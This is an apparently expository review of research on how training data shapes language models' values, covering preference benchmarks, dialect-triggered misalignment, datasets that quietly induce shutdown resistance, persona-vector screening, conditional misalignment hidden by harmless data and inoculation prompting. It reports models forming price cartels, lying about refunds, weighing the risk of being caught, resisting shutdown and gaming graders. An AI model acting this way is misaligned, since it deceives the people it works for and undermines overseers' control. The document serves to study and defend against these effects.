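Each prompt describes a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI products. In one set, the user wants an agent for legal work and always picks the one that avoids causing harm and gives frequent updates over the one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The test question switches which agent gives frequent updates, and the model has to predict the user's choice.

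| | First agent | Second agent | User picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, frequent updates | Corrects past errors, few updates | First agent |
| Test question | Avoids harm, few updates | Corrects past errors, frequent updates | ? |

A model that predicts the first agent in the test has followed the value, and one that predicts the second has followed the surface feature. The benchmark covers 11 values, including honesty, justice and respect for tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features that raters considered shallow on average. The researchers asked 12,000 such questions, each after as many as 40 examples, and calculated:

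generalisation rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the feature would score 0, and one that guessed would average 0.5. The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

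Model size made little difference. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons between models of the same family, and the average gap was 0.07. Telling the models to follow the user's underlying values over shallow preferences raised the average rate only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because the surface features often appeared in their written reasons.

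### Descriptions of a product

In the benchmark's published items, the surface features are properties of the product, such as whether an agent adapts to its user or always works the same way. The same kind of prompt generated every option, so even a preference for formality would appear as a description of an agent that uses formal titles, written in the same style as the other options. People sometimes misdescribe the benchmark as pairing kindness with formal writing and fairness with casual writing, a reading the paper's abstract encourages by using formal and informal language as its example.

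The benchmark therefore compares two kinds of stated claim about a product, one giving the value and the other giving the feature. The writing style stays much the same throughout.

The model predicts what someone else would choose, so the test doesn't measure the model's own values either. A model could predict well for a user whose values it would never express itself. The examples are only in the prompt, so the model's weights don't change. As with the slanted economics answers, a result from prompts is weak evidence about what training would do.

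### Is following the feature a mistake?

Ashkinaze and colleagues introduce their idea with the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that recommends only family doctors has misread the patient's preference, because most people would expect the explanations to matter more to the patient than the speciality.

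The lawyer's case is less clear. Someone who always picks the agent with frequent updates may just want frequent updates. The examples fit this explanation as well as they fit a concern about harm, so adding more of them doesn't change which is more likely.

This would explain why the rate hardly changed with the number of examples, from 0.31 with the fewest to 0.30 with 40. Ashkinaze and colleagues take this to mean that more examples didn't help the models, but more examples wouldn't have helped a perfect reasoner either. The rate mostly reflects what the models expected users to care about before the models had read anything.

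Those expectations may be sensible. Models followed a value more often if they rated it as uncommon and distinct from other values. They followed respect for tradition at a rate of 0.51, well above average. Nearly everyone wants to avoid harm, so knowing that a user does too barely helps predict which product they will buy, whereas a strong attachment to tradition distinguishes a person from others. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, but the result is what one would expect if the models were predicting people's choices.

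The value and the feature aren't fully separate in the lawyer's case. One of the examples presents frequent updates as a way to "prevent potential issues", which makes them part of avoiding harm. In the test question, the agent that is supposed to correct past errors looks for "potential communication errors", which also sounds like avoiding harm. A model that had correctly identified the user's value could still choose that agent.

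Human volunteers checked the items, but their task was easier because they were told which value the user preferred. They predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, and models given the same information did so 95% of the time. Nobody asked people to work out the value from the examples, so we don't know whether they would score above 0.30. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

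They also point out that the rate stayed below 0.5 even when the prompt told models to follow values. The ambiguity remains, because that instruction didn't name the value, and a model could reasonably count wanting to be kept informed as one of the user's values. Asking each model to name the user's value before it predicts would show whether it missed the value or noticed it but expected the feature to matter more.

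An older experiment with the same design suggests that models have no general preference for surface features. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For reviews, both versions strongly favoured sentiment over length or final punctuation. For questions about pairs of texts, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning.

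Si and colleagues don't treat either choice as wrong in itself, since a user could have intended either feature. When they added instructions that named the feature to use, the version trained to follow instructions went from using the surface feature about 31% of the time to 55%. This change is much larger than the three points in the *Deep Value Benchmark*, and naming the feature may be part of the reason.

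### Replies that differ in style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used text that varies in style. GPT-4o wrote two replies leaning towards opposite views on each of 24 questions, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o then rewrote the replies to be long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

The researchers gave six models a user's profile and asked which of two replies the user would prefer. Two were reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's replies during training, and four were ordinary language models acting as judges. The full profile contained about 200 statements of the user's values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four style preferences.

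Across 165,888 pairs of replies, even the best model chose correctly less than 75% of the time with the full profile. Accuracy was above 99% with only the relevant parts, partly because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly with that information. Still, the gap shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant facts among 200 others, though they could recognise a reply's stance and style well enough once they had those facts.

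In some pairs of replies, one matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the style match about two thirds of the time. They still favored style when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the long list of values in the full profile wasn't the cause.

This result is more relevant to style than the *Deep Value Benchmark*. The profile also states the user's values outright, so a failure to infer them from examples can't explain why the models followed style.

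Again, it is unclear whether the models made a mistake. A user who wants short replies will notice a long one immediately. But Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the reply that fits the user's values less well is sometimes only more neutral, and the user might not mind that. Asking real people to choose between the same replies would show how much they care about each difference.

When given no profile, the reward models tended to favour secular views, and most also favoured long, formal and difficult replies. If a developer trains a chatbot with such a model, a reply can earn a high score for its style even if it expresses a value the developer doesn't want. Style would then affect the chatbot's values by influencing which replies training rewards, without the chatbot inferring anything about an author.

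### Dialect as a condition for behaviour

A model reacts to style when the way a user writes changes its answer. It has learned from style when training on text in that style changes its answers to questions written in some other way. For a score that measures some value:

reaction = score when asked in style A − score when asked in style B, for the same model

learning = score after training on style A − score after training on style B, for the same plainly worded question

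The first difference can be large while the second is zero. Training can also teach a model to behave differently depending on how the user writes.

A preliminary study tested how Qwen2.5-14B responds to dialect. The researcher wrote a few test questions in standard American English, such as how to make money quickly, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite them in African American English. GPT-4o then scored the model's answers for alignment. The original model scored nearly the same in both dialects.

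The researcher also tested a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice given in response to standard English requests. On most test questions, its answers were better aligned when the user wrote in African American English, which suggests the misalignment was weaker in a dialect missing from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar dependence on context when they asked models to give their answers as Python strings.

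The evidence for this is thin, with only ten answers per question and at least two questions that didn't fit the pattern. Any unfamiliar wording might have had the same effect as the dialect, since Li, Dai and colleagues found less harmful answers to questions that were further from the training data. Rewriting the questions in legal English or Scots would help show whether the effect came from the dialect itself or from its unfamiliarity.

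In a third experiment, the researcher trained the model on about 7,000 medical conversations. Half paired requests in African American English with bad advice, and the other half paired requests in standard English with good advice. The trained model gave clearly less aligned answers to African American English on all the test questions, although it also gave some misaligned answers to standard English.

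A model can learn to treat one group of users worse because of how they write. But the model in this test learned the harmful behaviour from the content of the bad advice, and the dialect only determined when it appeared. Swapping the dialects in the training data would show whether African American English is an easier trigger than standard English or whether any consistent difference in writing would work as well.

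It might be easier, because models already associate African American English with negative traits. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) looked at the adjectives that models attach to people in housing scenarios. The figure for "shady" was 74% higher for a neighbour who used African American English than for one who used standard American English. The models therefore infer something about a person from dialect alone, though this doesn't show that training on text in the dialect would give a model those traits.

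A user's stated identity can affect a model differently from the user's dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B to complete about 2,200 sentences on sensitive subjects. It evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be a Black man and 116 times when the instruction was in African American English. They conclude that dialect gets around the model's safety training.

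In the control, which used a standard English instruction and stated no identity, the model evaded the task 95 times, close to the figure for African American English. This suggests that most of the difference comes from stating an identity. Each dialect also appeared in only one instruction, so the wording of that instruction could account for some of the remaining difference.

### Wording that makes a false claim more convincing

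Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the wording of a false claim affects whether models accept it. They replaced 3,462 facts with falsehoods, such as London being the capital of France, and expressed each in 19 ways. Some versions were formal, poetic or sarcastic. Others cited an authority, hedged the claim, or attributed it to the user's brother.

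After each claim, a model answered two yes-or-no questions, in this case whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It followed the claim if it answered no for Paris and yes for London, and followed its own knowledge if it answered the reverse. The researchers excluded facts the model didn't already know and any other combination of answers.

context-following rate = answers that follow the claim / (answers that follow the claim + answers that follow the model's knowledge)

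For example, a model that followed the claim 30 times and its own knowledge 70 times would have a rate of 0.3. The next table shows which wordings ranked significantly higher or lower than chance across 16 models.

| More convincing | Less convincing |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child | Reporting someone else's belief |
| Telling the model to remember the claim | Saying the claim might be true |
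| Formal language | Asking whether it is true |
| Citing an authority | Making it depend on a false condition |
| Asking the model to suppose it | |
| Emotional appeals | |

Larger models and those trained as chatbots generally resisted false claims better. One exception was Qwen3-8B, whose chatbot version followed the claims 18 points more often than its base model.

Only some of these differences concern style. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is a claim about the brother, so a model that isn't convinced by it has interpreted it correctly. If a user asks a model to suppose that London is the capital, the model may simply be following the request when it answers as though it were. The clearest evidence that style matters is that formal language was more convincing than average, while casual language was not. Sarcasm wasn't significantly less convincing than average,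 even though a sarcastic speaker implies that the claim is false. The test uses rankings, so it shows that these differences are consistent but not how large they are.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) found similar sensitivity in a different task, in which models had to confirm what a user believes, whether or not the belief is true. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. At 100% confidence, accuracy on false beliefs dropped by 18% to 48%, while accuracy on true beliefs hardly changed.

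How a model reacts to wording in a prompt is a poor guide to what it would learn from the same wording in training. In prompts, weakening a claim to "might be" or attributing it to someone else made models less likely to accept it. But when Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained a model on documents labeled as false, it still came to believe most of the claims. Prompting and training don't always have different effects, though. In CaML's training experiment, hedged passages about animals also weakened a model's preference for animal welfare.

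A researcher could use Du and colleagues' sentences for a direct comparison by training one copy of a model on the false claims in formal language and another on the same claims in casual language, then asking both copies plain questions about the facts. To test values instead, the researcher could use neutral, true statements in the two styles and ask about unrelated topics.

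## Choosing and checking training data

Most of the side effects described so far come from experiments designed to produce them, but Anthropic found one while training a commercial model. It had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents, and later discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, that it removed the training.

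Anthropic doesn't describe the training material or say when it made the discovery. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) write in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that a dataset resembling ordinary training data increased dishonesty "after deployment". Anthropic is vaguer, giving the case as an example of how "training environments" affect alignment. Such environments are usually tasks in which a model acts and receives a score, so there may have been no set of texts for anyone to read beforehand.

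Removing the training hurt performance on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the newer model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high. Removing the training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.8 also reasoned at such length that it often had to compress its notes and lost information. At a lower effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $7,971 and Opus 4.8 with $5,787.

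In return, Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and other recent Claude models, which had formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and didn't lie about refunds. But when it turned down a shady deal, its reasoning seemed to be about the risk of getting caught, while the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Opus 4.6 had also behaved deceptively, so either it had similar training or the business training wasn't the only cause.

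### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 small datasets that pose the same problem. Each has about 150 questions and answers, and each makes a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it lived in the 19th century. One dataset consists of everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The effects are often modest, and some don't reappear when the researchers repeat the training. Still, 72% of the datasets had their effect in all five other models tested, so most of the effects aren't specific to one model.

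The researchers scored each dataset for how natural it looks and how surprising its effect is. For naturalness, a language model sees two datasets and picks the one that looks more like part of a real training set. After many such comparisons, every dataset gets a rating, much as chess players do:

probability that the judge picks A over B = a / (a + b)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two datasets. If *a* is three times *b*, the judge should pick A 75% of the time. Many of the datasets were rated as natural as real training data from a public collection, but the insecure code was rated far lower.

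For surprise, three models read examples from a dataset and each picks the behaviour it causes from a list:

surprise = models that pick the wrong behaviour / 3

All three models were wrong about 20% of the datasets. In a harder version without a list, one model suggested four possible side effects, and a judge scored how close the best suggestion came. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched.

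Ye and colleagues then gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers. In 63% of their answers, the 21 who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset really caused. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, because most datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%.

Both scores are inflated because about 67% of the datasets in the study made the model resist shutdown. Always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 gave it often. It named the behaviour each dataset was meant to cause only 57% of the time, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown". On this stricter measure, the researchers scored 21% and guessing would score 12.5%. GPT-5.6 clearly did better than the researchers, but a developer shouldn't expect it to predict six side effects in seven.

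The researchers' accuracy fell towards chance as the surprise score rose. Among datasets with the same surprise score, their accuracy was 22 points above chance on the least natural datasets and 7 points above chance on the most natural. People who review data by reading it are therefore least likely to foresee the effects of the most natural datasets, which would also be the hardest to notice among other data.

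### Why filters for harmful statements miss these effects

A content filter scores texts one at a time, so it can miss a side effect that comes from what hundreds of texts have in common. For example, each text in a set of 208 outdated bird names is harmless on its own, so making the filter stricter doesn't help.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues showed that working filters can still miss data that misaligns a model. A safety classifier and GPT-4o each flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples in datasets of overtly bad medical and financial advice. But they flagged almost none of the false answers about recent events, which could make a model misaligned but weren't harmful to read.

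Harmful training data can pass every screen a developer applies, including lists of forbidden words. Ye and colleagues' datasets mostly exclude words that would reveal the behaviour they teach. The datasets that lead a model to recommend drink-driving were supposed to exclude even "car", "road" and "beer".

### Measuring data against persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a check that uses the model's internal state as well as the text. A persona vector is a direction in that state that corresponds to a trait, such as dishonesty. Before training, a team runs the model on each training answer and on the answer the model would have given by itself, then measures how far apart the two are along the vector:

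shift = (state on the training answer − state on the model's own answer) · v

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length one. Suppose each state had only two numbers, v was (0.6, 0.8), and the difference between the two states was (2, 1). The shift would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the average shift over the dataset is large and positive, training may push the model towards the trait.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried a version of this on their wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more wrong the answers were, the more dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism they showed, and the same traits grew in the models after training. The check would therefore have given a team useful warning.

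The check did worse at comparing two ways of teaching the same false fact. Bare assertions usually caused more misalignment than answers from a coherent imaginary world. Both kinds of data scored about the same on all eight vectors, so the scores could be used to detect that the data was false but not to predict how much misalignment it would cause.

Screening this way takes much less computation than training a model, but it requires access to the model's internal state, which companies selling fine-tuning as a service don't normally provide. The vectors may be reusable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in the pretraining of an OLMo model still changed the behaviour of the finished chatbot.

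A team must also decide in advance which traits to look for, and a vector for dishonesty won't show that training will make a model behave like a Victorian. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a related method, in which researchers turn a whole dataset into a direction, add that direction to a model not yet trained on that data, and ask the model questions. This method has the same limitation, because a bias towards some animal shows up only if somebody asks about animals.

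A feature that shifts during training doesn't necessarily cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 suspicious features in each of four models. Only 20% of these caused misalignment when added to a normal model, and how far a feature had shifted during training didn't predict whether it would.

### Tracing a value back to the data

When a model has picked up an unwanted value, a developer can try to find where it came from. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* does this for Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have published the data and a copy of the model for every stage of training. The researchers ranked the model's values after each stage, using 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other, such as emotional support against frankness.

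Training on example answers made the model more cautious. The next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made it less cautious again, even though the model's developers had curated the pairs. Testing after every stage takes fairly little effort and helps narrow down the source of such changes.

Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples is harder. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model had begun to validate the delusions of users who seemed psychotic. The researchers scored every pair by how much it had contributed to this behaviour. In the top-scoring pair, the preferred answer complied with a request that the rejected one refused. The lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal. A developer can delete high-scoring pairs and train again, which should reduce the behaviour, but the scores don't explain why the model learned from one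 pair and not the other. The top score also doesn't show that a pair taught the model anything general, because some pair will always score highest.

The researchers tried to predict the changes from the data, using a direction for each value, much like a persona vector. The predicted and actual changes were positively correlated in most of the models they tested. For broad datasets, comparing the meaning of the texts worked surprisingly well without access to the model's internal state. For a dataset of buggy code, only the internal state gave a useful prediction, because the text looks like ordinary programming.

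The researchers call these results somewhat inconclusive. Many values rise and fall together depending on how readily a model refuses requests, so a method may appear to predict dozens of changes when it has predicted only that the model will become more or less cautious. A 1% sample of the data gave about the same predictions as the full set, so the check is practical and takes little compute. This also suggests that the values were spread throughout the data, in which case deleting the worst few examples wouldn't remove them.

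### Asking a model to predict the side effects

A developer can also show a language model a sample of the data and ask what the data might teach. This takes even fewer resources and doesn't require a list of traits. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that developers should do this in addition to having people read the data. They also found that larger models weren't reliably more accurate.

Every dataset in the study had a side effect, so the results don't show how often a model would wrongly flag harmless data. This matters if a developer discards data because a model flagged it, but much less if the developer tests each suggestion after a trial run, since a wrong guess then leads to only one unnecessary test.

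### Mixing in harmless data

Adding unrelated data can weaken a side effect, as it did when Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat mixed slanted economics answers with an equal number of generic ones. It can also hide a side effect. Dubiński and colleagues use "conditional misalignment" to mean harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

A little harmless data was enough to hide the problem. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and 10% were harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual test questions. When the questions also asked for the answer as a Python string, 25% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still led to some misaligned answers to the Python version of the questions.

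Mixing harmless chat into the training data counteracts a general change in the model, but not one confined to coding tasks. The usual test questions resemble chat, so they measure only the behavior that the mixture has corrected and can miss a change that remains in coding tasks.

Training on harmless data afterwards has a similar effect. GPT-4o then rarely gave misaligned answers, even when it wrote them as Python strings. Dubiński and colleagues describe a more worrying result from work at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training removed the models' misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where they acted as agents.

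Both methods still reduce total harm, since most users never write prompts that resemble the bad data. But a developer who sees a clean test result may stop looking for the harm that remains.

### Inoculation prompting

When a team can't remove the data that causes a problem, it can use inoculation prompting, which keeps the data but adds an instruction that names or explains the unwanted trait. For insecure code, the researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" above every training example and left it out when they tested the model. Since the instruction already makes flawed code more likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. A teacher's request for insecure examples probably works similarly.

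The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version that uses persona vectors instead of words. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning shifts the model toward that trait, so the weights don't have to change to fit the trait in the data.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, but someone has to know which trait to name, and the sentence can become a trigger for that trait.

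Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the harmless facts from Hitler's biography. They mixed the 90 facts with 3,000 ordinary examples and gave the questions about the facts a distinctive formatting instruction, which they kept in the tests. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. To inoculate it, they trained it again with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the persona no longer appeared in tests without a system prompt. The next table shows the results for those nine runs when the tests included a system prompt.

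| System prompt in the test | How often the model said it was Hitler |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never |
| The same prompt as in training | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 0% to 90%, depending on the training run |

Even a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters made it respond as Hitler in a substantial share of answers. The model had apparently associated the persona with the prompt's words more than with their meaning. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led inoculated models trained on insecure code to give misaligned answers, but did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1.

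The wording of the inoculation prompt makes a large difference. When the prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only with very similar prompts. But a team can't tell beforehand which wording will work this well. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers for it.

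Training a model on its own answers may produce less misalignment than training it on another model's. Researchers had GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model write false answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set with an inoculation prompt. When the test repeated that prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on its own text, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a repeat with two other models, using a model's own text helped one but not the other.

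Including written reasoning in the training answers seemed to help more. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it was associated with a drop in the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate also fell to 6.3% when the researchers used the same reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted. So most of the improvement must have come from something other than the reasoning text, such as its format or differences in the answers.

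### Neutralising or varying the style

Even if style can convey values, the evidence gives little reason to expect much from rewriting all training data in one neutral voice. Putting right-leaning economics answers into ChatGPT's friendly tone made extreme answers rarer but left most of the political slant. Rewriting with a model can also leave hidden traces of that model in the data, and it could add risk, since Vetter and colleagues got clear misalignment only from model-written text.

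A neutral voice is also some group's way of writing, usually standard, educated English. Rewriting training data in that voice removes other ways of writing and some of their meaning. In African American English, for example, "she be working" means that she works regularly. If a model meant to change only the style rewrites this as "she is working", it also changes the claim.

People who write in a dialect that no longer appears in the training data may then get a worse model. Misalignment learned from standard English seemed to weaken in African American English, and good behaviour might weaken too.

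Filtering by style has similar drawbacks. A filter against swearing would remove a lot of friendly conversation as well as abusive text. A filter based on the features that Vetter and colleagues linked to misalignment would delete first-person accounts of abuse along with villain stories, because the accounts activate some of the same features. The survivors who wrote those accounts are not bad models for a chatbot's values, and deleting their writing also removes some of the text that explains why coercion is wrong.

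Varying the style seems a better approach. A team can have several people write each kind of answer, in several registers, so that no style always goes with one kind of behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Murray and colleagues on how models can learn accidental links between format and content when each batch of training data has its own format. If every refusal in the data is formal, for example, a model may become more willing to comply when a user writes casually.

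Using several writers costs more than having one model write everything, and the evidence that it protects a model's values is indirect. It also won't remove a slant that all the writers share. It needn't make the model's character less consistent, since a persona can stay the same across registers, but synthetic persona pretraining didn't test this because it used a single voice.

### An order of checks before fine-tuning

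A team with a new dataset could work through these checks from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Read a random sample and write down what kind of person or assistant would give all these answers. Include the choice of topics and anything the answers consistently leave out.
2. Show the sample to models from several developers and ask for likely side effects. Add a test for each plausible suggestion.
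3. Run a harm filter, and compare about 1% of the data with persona vectors if the model's internal state is available. Treat a high score as a reason to investigate and a low one as weak reassurance.
4. Train a small trial model more than once, since some side effects appear in only some runs. Train a control on the same questions with plain answers, and ask both models questions unrelated to the data, some of them multiple-choice.
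5. Repeat those questions with the system prompts, formats, topics and stock phrases that appear in the training data. If the team used an inoculation prompt, test that prompt, a harmless variation and its opposite. If the model will act as an agent, test it as one.
6. If a problem appears, remove or rewrite the part of the data that causes it and train again from the earlier model. Adding harmless examples to the affected model is quicker, but then the tests in step 5 matter even more.
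7. During reinforcement learning, read what the model does as well as what it is given. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used another model to summarise several hundred thousand training episodes, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.
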